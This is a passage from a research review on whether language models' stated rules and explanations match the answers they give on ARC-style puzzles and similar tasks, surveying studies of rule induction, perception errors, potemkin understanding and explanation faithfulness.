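Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the two abilities separately in *MIRAGE*, a dataset of puzzles about short lists of single-digit numbers. A typical hidden rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], so that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The rules use five basic operations: adding entries, copying them, swapping them, multiplying by a constant and adding another, and filling positions with a fixed number. A program can generate any number of examples of each rule.

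The model sees five examples. In the rule induction test, it has to state the rule. In the example inference test, which uses a separate prompt, it has to give the output for a new input. In the main runs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to answer in a fixed format that did not allow written reasoning. The table gives the accuracy on plain lists.

| Model | 3 numbers: states the rule | 3 numbers: answers a new example | 8 numbers: states the rule | 8 numbers: answers a new example |
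| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 79% | 24% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% | 33% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% | 46% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 26% | 0% | 6% |

Models usually did better at answering than at stating the rule, often by a wide margin, though on the longest lists GPT-4 and Llama 3 did better at stating the rule. The same gap appeared in most cases when Li and colleagues presented the rules as stories about trading or diets, as Python functions, or as operations on letters. They conclude that the models' correct answers mostly do not depend on finding the correct rule.

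An obvious objection is that stating a rule is harder than giving an answer. The rule has to be right about every position for every possible input, while the answer only has to be right for one input. If a model's rule is that the last number is always 7, the rule is wrong, but the model can still answer [11, 11, 7] in the example above.

Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by altering one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by about three quarters on both tests, from 50% to 13% at stating rules and from 66% to 15% at answering. This shows that the answers depended heavily on the examples and were not easy guesses. The two tests may still not be equally demanding, because a partly correct rule scores zero when the model has to state the rule but may be enough to produce the right answer.

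The same problem affects another of their experiments. They added examples one at a time and recorded when the model first stated the right rule and when it first answered a fixed test input correctly. The correct answer usually came first. This is quite possible if the model works from a partial rule, though it would be odd if the model needed the complete one.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) designed a fairer comparison in *Beyond Prediction*. Their inputs have seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule based on only some of the attributes labels each input yes or no. They gave models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. They then applied each model's stated rule to new inputs and compared the results with the model's direct answers to the same inputs, rather than asking whether the stated rule was perfect.

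The models' direct answers were right 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of rule. Applying the rules they stated gave the right answer only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules gave wrong answers for about a third of the inputs that the models had answered correctly, and they typically listed almost every attribute as relevant. A slightly wrong rule would still give mostly right answers, so an overly strict standard cannot explain this gap.

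Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained it only to state rules, the share it stated correctly rose from 0% to 96%, but its direct answers fell from 64% correct to 50%, no better than chance. The model could state the right rule almost every time without using it to answer. When they trained it on both tasks together, it got 97% of rules and 98% of answers right. Stating a rule and answering by it therefore seem to be separable skills in these models, although training can make the answers match the stated rules.

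Both studies usually asked for the rule and the answer in separate prompts. An ARC model that states a rule and a grid, however, gives both in one response and may have reasoned at length first. In MIRAGE, writing a chain of thought narrowed the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy in stating list rules and in answering new examples. With it, the model stated 50% of the rules and answered 57% of the examples correctly, compared with 46% and 76% when it responded directly.

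However, most of that narrowing came from worse answers. GPT-4o also dropped to 56% when it had to write a rule and then apply it. It did better when it answered directly, which is some of the best evidence in MIRAGE that it reaches its direct answers without using such a rule.

### Answering from similar examples

Li and colleagues think the model reaches its answers by comparing the test input with similar examples, separately from its stated reasoning. If the test input is [3, 4, 7] and one example turns [3, 3, 7] into [10, 10, 7], the model can start from that example's output and adjust it slightly. They call this neighbour-based reasoning.

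They tested the idea by controlling how close the examples were to the test input. They counted an example as near if each of its numbers was within 1 of the number in the same position in the test input, and as far if every number differed by more than 1. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o answered 66% of test inputs correctly when the examples were random, 84% when they were all near and 49% when they were all far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 68%, 90% and 60% correctly.

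GPT-4o's success was also concentrated near the inputs it had already solved. In one condition, once it had solved a test input, it solved more than 90% of other inputs within a distance of 1. In another condition, where the other inputs came from the whole range, it solved about half. A model that had found the full rule should do about equally well across the range.

Still, the models cannot be relying on similarity alone. To get from [10, 10, 7] to [11, 11, 7], the model has to work out that raising the middle number by one raises the first two outputs by one and leaves the third unchanged, which is a good part of the rule. The models also got about half of the answers right with no near examples. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude write a rule for such cases and then apply it, the models got 74% right, so they could often work from a rule.

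It is also unclear how far this account extends to ARC. Li and colleagues prove that all their list operations are continuous, which means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Many ARC rules are not continuous. In the puzzle about black squares, changing a single cell can change which object has the most, and therefore the whole output. A nearby example would be a poor guide in such a puzzle. Puzzles also have only about three demonstrations, and these rarely include one that differs from the test input by just a few cells. A model might still draw on similar puzzles from its training, but MIRAGE does not test that.

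### A solver that writes nothing

Some programs solve ARC puzzles without producing any text. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), a group at MIT, built one called Vision ARC and described it in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* It treats each puzzle as an image to transform into another image, and it has no language component and no training on text. The basic network has 18 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny compared with a leading language model. It works as follows:

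1. The researchers first train the network on the 400 ARC training puzzles, with about 1,000 extra generated examples of each.
2. For a new puzzle, they continue training the network on that puzzle's demonstrations, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. This takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.
3. The program enlarges the test input by a random amount, places it at a random position on a 64 by 64 canvas, and predicts a colour for every cell.
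4. It repeats the prediction for 510 such placements and submits the two most common grids. The puzzle counts as solved if either is correct.

A single network of this kind solved 54.5% of the puzzles in ARC-1's public evaluation set. Combining it with a second type of network, and repeating the puzzle-specific training four times for each, raised the score to 60.4%. People averaged 60.2% in an earlier study. On ARC-AGI-2, the combined system reached 11.1%.

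Vision ARC therefore shows that a program can solve more than half of these puzzles from the demonstrations without writing out any steps. This makes it more plausible that a language model could do the same internally and write its explanation separately. But it is not evidence that language models do so, because they have a different design and the best of them score far higher.

The network doesn't put a rule into words, but after training on a puzzle it transforms any input grid in a definite way, and that amounts to a rule even if nobody can read it off. Hu and colleagues found signs that the network picks up some of the right structure. In a puzzle where cells had to take their colour from a palette elsewhere in the grid, the network used the correct palette cell for each cell checked. Its internal codes for similar training puzzles also tended to be close together, as with puzzles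 that combine two patterns using a logical operation like AND or OR.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, has proposed a more general account of how language models reach their answers, which he calls approximate retrieval. Kambhampati (2024) explains in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a database looks up a stored record exactly, whereas a language model "probabilistically reconstruct[s] completions for the prompt word by word". Because the model is not guaranteed to reproduce anything it has seen, it combines pieces of what it has seen, which makes it both creative and unreliable. He argues that people can easily mistake this for reasoning, because a model trained on enough questions and answers will often produce the right answer without working it out.

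Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30% of the problems. The group then disguised the names of the objects and actions but left the logic unchanged. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs still solved the problems easily. Retrieval from training text would explain this well, since the disguised problems no longer resemble that text.

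The closest equivalent on ARC is the symbol swap by Beger and colleagues, which lowered GPT-5.2's score. But a drop in accuracy does not prove that a model is retrieving answers, because a model that reasons could do so less well with unfamiliar symbols.

By 2026 Kambhampati had extended the hypothesis to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that their behavior lies "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He finds it implausible that a model would describe its steps accurately before giving a solution, because the way these models are trained makes that "a much harder task than just guessing the solution".

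He compares the reasoning trace to mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks the words can make the model more likely to retrieve a good answer even if they don't describe how it got there. He bases this partly on experiments that alter the traces.

His argument about difficulty seems weaker for ARC than for questions with short answers. To guess a large grid, a model has to get hundreds of cells right at once, and writing down intermediate steps may well be easier. Vision ARC shows that a network can sometimes solve the puzzles without such steps, but only after special training on each puzzle.

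OpenAI's Bubeck rejects Kambhampati's view. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Bubeck told the magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He invited sceptics to read the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, prepared by two experts with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' raw traces private, so outsiders cannot check whether the steps match the result.

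The proof is still hard for the retrieval hypothesis to explain, because nobody had written it down for a model to retrieve. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement, but he thinks that models learn what the steps of a proof look like from a huge number of examples and can then combine such steps into a plausible result for someone to verify. That may be true, but if approximate retrieval can produce new and correct proofs of famous problems, it is hard to say what a model would have to do to count as reasoning. The hypothesis makes its clearest predictions when researchers change how a problem is presented but keep its logic, as in the Blocks World test.

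### Evidence from later models

GPT-4 and GPT-4o came before the training methods that teach models to reason at length, and Liu and colleagues also tested models without that training. Results like the 35 explanations out of 83 may therefore be weak evidence about current models.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, on *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one kind of game, the player must work out from accounts of past adventures how a guardian's traits determine which weapon defeats it, then fetch the right weapon for a new guardian. The researchers measured how efficiently players succeeded and whether they could state the rule.

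Models that play these games well also tend to state the rules better, which counts against a complete split between answers and explanations, but the link is weaker than in people. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 among models and 0.85 among people, though only seven people took part. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated. On average, people beat the best model by 13% at playing and by 30% at stating the rule.

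*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that take images as well as text. Models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. Correlations like these are weak evidence that the rule produces the answer, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

Training a model to reason does not always make it better at finding rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight models on games with hidden special rules. On one of the chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. These were early reasoning models, and the test measured how well they found rules, not whether they followed them.

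Beger and colleagues found that stated rules closely matched grids on ARC-style puzzles. This leaves much less room for explanations unrelated to the answer than Lee and colleagues' results with GPT-4o did.

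## The view that models understand more than their grids show

A model can also state the intended rule but give a wrong grid, which scores zero. Some researchers therefore think that grid scores can understate how well models reason. They blame mistakes in reading the grids, which a model must do correctly before it can find a rule, and in writing out the answer, where every cell must be right.

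Other researchers see the same mismatch as a sign that the model never understood the rule it stated.

### Intended rules with wrong grids

Beger and colleagues found many such answers when they gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as images. One image showed the demonstrations and another showed the test input, but the model still had to answer with an array of digits. Accuracy fell sharply for the grids and less for the rules.

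The table combines the study's shares for correct and wrong grids. All figures are percentages of the 480 test inputs. The models could run Python code.

| Model and setting | Correct grid | Intended rule | Intended rule, wrong grid | Correct grid, no intended rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, digits | 75.6 | 57.3 | 2.3 | 20.6 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 19.6 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0 | 57.5 | 13.3 | 10.8 |
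| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4 | 46.0 | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 1.3 |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they gave a correct grid. The gap was smallest for Claude, at 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.7). With digits, o3 and Gemini each stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid on only 11 test inputs. Their grid scores therefore understate how often they found the intended rule from images but overstate it from digits.

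Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the image puzzles but got only 5.6% of the grids right. Adding Python at the same reasoning effort raised the grid score by 24 percentage points and the share of intended rules by only 10. The models often used Python's computer vision libraries to find the size and contents of a grid, so much of o3's difficulty was probably in reading the image.

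Beger and colleagues also looked for "visual errors", where a grid was wrong or did not fit its rule, and misperceiving the image seemed to be at least part of the cause. Typical cases were a grid of the wrong size, an object slightly out of place, or a colour given the wrong digit. Excluding answers with an unusable grid or an unclear rule, they found visual errors in 49.1% of o3's answers, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. These figures rely on judgements about causes, and a missing row might come from a mistake in writing out the grid rather than in perceiving the image.

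The stated rule described the grid o3 produced in 97.4% of its visual answers, even though o3 often gave the intended rule with a wrong grid. This could happen if o3 applied the right rule to an input it had misread, or if the reviewers overlooked small errors in size and placement. In either case, most of these wrong grids seem to show the right kind of transformation, which suggests that o3 had some grasp of the rule.

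Answer length seems to matter too. With images, o3 scored 53% on Count, where the answers are short, and 23% on Clean Up, where they are long. People scored 61% on Count and 89% on Clean Up.

Even so, the models would do worse with images than with digits if they were judged only by their stated rules. The share of o3's rules that matched the intended one fell from 57% with digits to 40% with images, and Claude's fell from 58% to 14%. The models may have misread the demonstrations and so missed the rule, or they may reason less well from pictures. It is impossible to tell which from the stated rules, because a misread demonstration can lead to a rule that looks like a reasoning mistake.

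### Describing each image before looking for the rule

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two explanations. They suspected that models do worse than people on such puzzles mainly because they see them poorly. Their experiment has two stages:

1. A model looks at one image at a time and describes it in words. Its instructions tell it to note what people see at once, such as objects, colours and shapes.
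2. A model receives the descriptions along with the original images, infers the rule and answers.

The model describes each image separately, so it cannot add hints about the rule by comparing an input with its output. Wang and colleagues argue that any improvement must therefore come from better perception.

They used three datasets. Mini-ARC uses ARC's format with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two sets of line drawings and decides which set a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up.

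| Dataset | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker open-weight model. When it used GPT-4o's descriptions instead of its own, its score on ACRE rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% GPT-4o scored alone. Most of the difference between the two models on this dataset therefore came from how well they described the pictures.

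Wang and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, 50 ACRE puzzles and 100 Bongard-LOGO puzzles, and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Adding up the three datasets gives these counts:

| Earliest mistake | Images only | With descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread a demonstration | 92 | 54 |
| Inferred the wrong rule | 15 | 28 |
| Misread the test input | 11 | 8 |
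| Misapplied the rule | 2 | 6 |
| All failures | 120 | 96 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 failures (86%) began with a perception error, nearly always in a demonstration. If the same is true of ConceptARC, many of the incorrect rules that Beger and colleagues recorded for image inputs may also have come from misread demonstrations.

However, counting only the earliest mistake hides later ones. With descriptions, the model made 41 fewer perception errors but 17 more reasoning errors, so in many cases it read the puzzle correctly and then failed anyway. GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles. The method also assumes that the written reasoning shows where the model went wrong, which is itself in dispute.

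The two groups also have a deeper disagreement about what counts as perception. Wang and colleagues treat spotting the objects in a grid as perception and instruct the model to do it, while the Santa Fe group counts it as part of abstraction. If a model treats what a person sees as a square as scattered cells, Wang and colleagues would say it has a perception problem, and the Santa Fe group would say it lacks an abstraction.

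Reasoning errors also remain common on other visual tests. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), perception and reasoning errors together accounted for about 90% of mistakes. Most of the reasoning errors were wrong rules or made-up inferences rather than calculation errors.

### The same rule in two formats

Fixing the rule and changing only the format in which the model applies it isolates application more cleanly. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) did this on ARC puzzles in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*. They had each model state a rule from the demonstrations, then gave it that rule, the demonstrations and the test input, and asked for the output grid.

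| Model | Rule from digits, applied with digits | Rule from images, applied with digits | Rule from images, applied with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The last two columns use the same rules, which o4-mini had already stated, but it lost 20.5 points when it had to apply them with images. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model looking at a 20 by 20 grid often cannot tell what is in a particular cell and confuses it with its neighbours. This is strong evidence that a model can have a usable rule and still give a wrong grid because of the format.

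The rules from images also led to slightly more correct grids than the rules from digits, whereas in the Santa Fe results images led to fewer intended rules. These findings may not conflict, because in this experiment the model saw the demonstrations again as digits when it applied the rule, so it could have repaired a poor rule or ignored it. It may also have benefited from seeing the puzzle in both formats.

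Zhang and colleagues also noticed that rules from images tended to describe connected shapes and patterns, while rules from digits relied more on statistics such as how often each number occurs. This supports the suspicion that the textual setting itself encourages some unintended rules.

### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Representing grids as digits also causes problems when the grids are large. The blogger anokas argued this in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, published in December 2024, just after OpenAI announced o3. A model receives a grid as one long string, so two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart.

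anokas compared models' success with the total number of cells in a puzzle's demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, while most puzzles have around 1,024. People's success did not depend on size. o3 could cope with perhaps 4,096 cells, so its sudden jump in score may partly reflect an ability to handle bigger grids. Some of o3's failures also looked clerical: it seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or gave a grid of the wrong size.

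To test the effect of size directly, anokas took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small early reasoning model, had solved on the first try, and doubled every row and column. A 10 by 10 grid became 20 by 20, showing the same picture with four times as many cells. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles.

Random variation explains some of this drop. ARC Prize had earlier recorded o1-mini as solving 57 puzzles, and it solved only these 39 again when anokas retested it. At that rate of about 68%, it would solve around 27 of the 39 on another attempt at the original size, still far more than 8.

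The experiment shows that grid size affects performance, but not why. anokas points out that o1-mini may have failed to understand the larger puzzle, or may have understood it and written the answer badly. The model's stated rules would have helped to tell these apart, but only its grids were checked. Enlarging a puzzle can also change it slightly, since a single cell becomes a 2 by 2 block. Current leading models solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles, so grid size can no longer be limiting them much on that set.

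### Proposing rules and applying them

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, compared two ways of applying the same stated rules: with a computer program, and with the model that had proposed them. They mainly used GPT-4. On MiniARC, which has 5 by 5 grids, their method worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 sees three examples, as digits, and proposes five rules in words.
2. GPT-4 translates each rule into a Python program, and a computer runs it on the examples.
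3. The method keeps the rule that gets the most examples right.
4. If that rule still fails on an example, GPT-4 sees the expected and actual outputs and proposes five new rules. The process stops when a rule fits every example, or after three rounds.

They then tested the final rule on three new inputs for each of 130 puzzles. In a separate test, GPT-4 received only its own final rule and a new input and had to produce the output itself.

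| How the answer was produced | New inputs correct | Puzzles with all three correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 answers directly, without stating a rule | 33.1% | 13.8% |
| Program runs a single proposed rule | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Program runs the best of five rules | 12.8% | 9.2% |
| Program runs the best rule after up to three rounds | 18.7% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4 applies those same final rules | 10.8% | 5.4% |

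GPT-4 therefore applied its own rules correctly only a little more than half as often as the program did. Asking it to think step by step raised its score only to 12.1%. The gap was larger on MiniSCAN, a dataset of tasks that involve translating made-up commands into sequences of colours. The program got every new example right in 85% of these tasks, and GPT-4 did so in none.

GPT-4 wrote the Python programs itself, so it had interpreted the rules well enough to turn them into code. This makes it hard to dismiss the rules as meaningless, and suggests that GPT-4 was bad at carrying out a long procedure without running code. The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the method had kept the rules whose programs worked on the examples.

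Qiu and colleagues' description of language models as phenomenal at proposing rules fits their other datasets better than MiniARC. On MiniARC, even the best rules gave the right output for fewer than one in five new inputs, and many were clumsy. For a puzzle resembling Tetris, one person wrote "Drop the object" and explained that a full row disappears, while GPT-4 listed conditions for replacing 4s and 1s depending on their neighbours.

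GPT-4 also got more individual inputs right by answering directly than by using its rules. This fits the view that direct answers do not come from a stated rule, and it limits what the experiment can show about hidden understanding. Some of those direct answers may have come from pattern matching, since GPT-4 got all three inputs right on only 13.8% of the puzzles.

The team repeated the test with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It answered 1.3% of new inputs correctly when given coloured grids. Programs based on its rules got 6.0% right, but GPT-4V got 0.5% right when it applied the rules itself. These scores are very low, but they follow the same pattern that Beger and colleagues later found with images.

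By 2025, applying a rule to digits had become much less of an obstacle. o3 did about as well on ConceptARC without Python as with it. A gap between understanding a rule and applying it can still appear when applying it takes many steps. In the text games of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini did better at answering questions about the hidden rule than at acting on it. Its two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.10 in one family of games and 0.27 in another.

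### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the opposite view of a model that can state a rule but not use it. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, then writes a poem in which the relevant words do not rhyme. When asked, it recognises that they do not. The researchers say that no person who understood the explanation would give this combination of answers.

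The argument starts from why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out every misunderstanding. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions for which any person whose *f* agrees with *f*\* on the whole set must have *f* = *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone set but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Exams designed for people are then not valid tests of the model, because it can misunderstand the concept in ways that people do not.

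On ARC, this means stating the intended rule may be good evidence of understanding in a person but not in a model. If so, o3's 40.0% rate of stating the intended rule with images would be weak evidence of its competence.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured this problem by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to identify, produce and edit examples. The average failure rates, which they call potemkin rates, were 0.55 for identifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The 0.55 is on a scale where 1 means guessing, and corresponds to wrong answers on about 28% of the questions.

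One published objection is that a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either, because students often memorise a definition and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who define these concepts correctly fail the same tasks, so it is hard to say how unusual the models are. They reply that the models made mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, but they support this with selected examples.

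They also considered whether a definition alone is too weak a keystone. When they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well, its performance on further questions improved only modestly. This result is a better reply because it does not depend on what people can do.

The potemkin argument is also hard to apply to ARC because it relies on failures that understanding should prevent, and copying hundreds of cells without a mistake is a poor test of understanding. LeGris and colleagues list finding the correct rule but carrying out only part of it among the ordinary errors on these puzzles. A person filling in a 20 by 20 grid may well miss a cell, and nobody would conclude that the person did not understand the rule.

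*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives more troubling evidence of incoherence. The researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its answer was an example. On a scale where 0 means full consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were much more consistent, at 0.03 and 0.04. Reasoning models did not do clearly better on a second test, in which a model graded its own answers to questions it had written. GPT-4o's potemkin rate on that test was 0.46 and o3-mini's was 0.66.

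### How to tell the two readings apart

Suppose a model states "keep only the largest shape" and then outputs a grid with a row missing. To find out why, an experimenter could ask it to copy the test input before transforming it. If the copy lacks the same row, and the output is what the rule would give for that copy, the model applied its rule to a misread grid. If the copy is perfect but the output keeps the smallest shape, misreading cannot explain the mistake.

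The experimenter could also make the answer easier to write without simplifying the rule. A model that understands the rule should improve a lot when it gets digits instead of an image, a smaller grid, or permission to run its rule as code, whereas a model with potemkin understanding should keep making mistakes even on small, clear grids. The results from Zhang and colleagues favour the first prediction for the change from images to digits, and o3's improvement with Python favours it for running code.

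Recognising a correct answer requires even less writing. *PotARCin* contains mismatched pairs of input and output grids, which can test whether a model knows what its rule should produce. Some pairs use a similar output from another example of the same puzzle, and others use wrong answers that people gave. A model that rejects these pairs but cannot write the correct grid probably knows the rule and has trouble producing the output. A model that accepts them may not understand the rule it stated, although it could also be following a different rule that fits the demonstrations.

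Misreading can spoil this test too, so it works best with small grids and digits. People should also take it under the same conditions, because the potemkin argument depends on models failing where people who can state the rule would succeed.

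## The view that stated rules are a usable guide

When a model fails a puzzle, its stated rule often suggests why. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead stated that the solver should sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule works on the demonstrations, but Gemini's grid for the test input was wrong, probably because the rule doesn't take position into account and so fails when the two smallest shapes are not at the top and bottom.

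People who defend stated rules can argue that a reader who knows the rule usually knows what kind of transformation the model carried out, even if the rule is unintended or wrong. This is a weaker claim than saying that the rule records the network's computation. Beger and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They call the rules reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, and their comparison of intended and unintended rules depends on that assumption.

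### How often the rule describes the grid

The team checked by hand whether the rules stated by o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accurately described the grids that came with them. One member judged each rule against its grid, whether or not the grid was correct, and the group discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. They checked only the medium-effort setting in which models could run Python, and left out answers with a missing or badly formatted grid or a missing or unclear rule.

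| Model | Aligned, digits | Aligned, images | Rule missing or unclear, digits | Rule missing or unclear, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.4% | 96.6% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

*The last two columns combine the study's shares for correct and wrong grids.*

The exclusions matter most for Claude. An unclear rule is not a usable guide. If the team had counted unclear rules as failures, Claude's alignment would have been at most 86% with digits and 83% with images.

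Many of the aligned answers are also uninformative, because a model that states the intended rule and gives the correct grid will match automatically. This accounts for 55% of o3's answers with digits. The wrong grids are a better test. o3 got 117 of the 480 grids wrong with digits, but its rule failed to describe its grid in at most 9 answers, so in most of its failures the rule described the wrong grid reasonably well. This is evidence against the idea that o3's rules were unrelated to its answers.

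The standard was fairly loose, though. With images, o3 stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid on 94 test inputs. The intended rule produces the correct grid, so none of those 94 grids matched its stated rule exactly. Yet the team counted at most 12 of o3's answers with images as misaligned, so it must have accepted most of the 94 for showing the right kind of change, despite errors in size, position or colour. A high alignment figure therefore means that the stated rule usually describes the transformation, but a reader could not rely on it to reproduce the model's grid exactly.

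### Why the 2024 results were so much worse

Lee and colleagues found much less consistency in GPT-4o. In 35 of the 83 puzzles it solved, its explanation could not have produced the correct answer. They looked only at solved puzzles and checked whether the explanation led to the correct answer, while the Santa Fe team also looked at wrong grids and checked whether the rule described whatever grid the model gave.

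But the two questions are nearly the same on solved puzzles, because the model's grid is the correct answer. Even if all of o3's misaligned rules came with correct grids, only 2.5% of its correct grids would have misaligned rules. The same worst case for Claude is 14%, still far below GPT-4o's 42%. So the choice of which answers to count cannot explain the gap, although reading the explanations more strictly might account for some of it.

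Several other things changed at once:

- o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a long reasoning trace before answering. A model that has already tried and rejected several rules has more chance to settle on one that fits its grid.
- The Santa Fe prompt asked for a single rule next to the grid. Lee and colleagues judged a step-by-step solution, which offers more places to go wrong than a one-sentence summary.
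- The newer models could run Python. If a short program produced the grid, the model only had to describe the program. Nobody on the team judged alignment without Python, so the size of this effect is unknown.
- The ConceptARC puzzles are simpler than most of the original ARC puzzles, so their rules are easier to put into words.

Training to reason seems the most likely main cause, because it also greatly improved the grid scores. GPT-4o got at most 15% of the ConceptARC grids right, while o3 got about three quarters. But this is a guess. The Santa Fe team gave GPT-4o almost the same prompt but recorded only its grid accuracy. Labelling GPT-4o's rules as well would show how much of the improvement came from the models.

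### Rules that a model composes after finding the grid

A more basic limit of alignment is that it doesn't show whether the rule guided the model to the grid. Although the prompt asked for the rule before the grid, a reasoning model writes both after its trace, and by then it may already have found the grid. It could have done so by analogy, by trial and error or by a messy series of special cases, then written a tidy rule to fit, and the answer would still count as aligned.

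A good way to separate these cases is to look at other inputs. A rule composed to fit one grid only has to be right about that grid, while a rule that guided the model should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea, though not with grids. Their questions have two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whom a self-driving car should hit. The test has four steps:

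1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

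*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanation made every prediction correct.

All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, gave explanations that helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, since a stronger model should be able to write an equally useful explanation if explanations were only plausible stories made up afterwards.

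But even with the best explanations, about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, and between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The explanation fully matched the first answer, so it would have passed a check like rule-grid alignment.

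The same method could work on ConceptARC, where each puzzle has three test inputs. A second person or model would read the rule stated for one input and predict the grid for another. However, models do not state the same rule every time. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test inputs, with digits and without Python, and the three rules fell into the same class (intended, unintended or incorrect) in only 54% to 56% of cases. A rule may therefore describe one answer well without describing a stable strategy.

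*PotARCin* gives stronger evidence of this from newer models. Besides writing its rule as a program, each model judges whether pairs of grids follow the rule, creates a pair, repairs a faulty one, and works backwards from an output to a possible input. The models often contradicted their programs in these tasks, even when the programs were correct.

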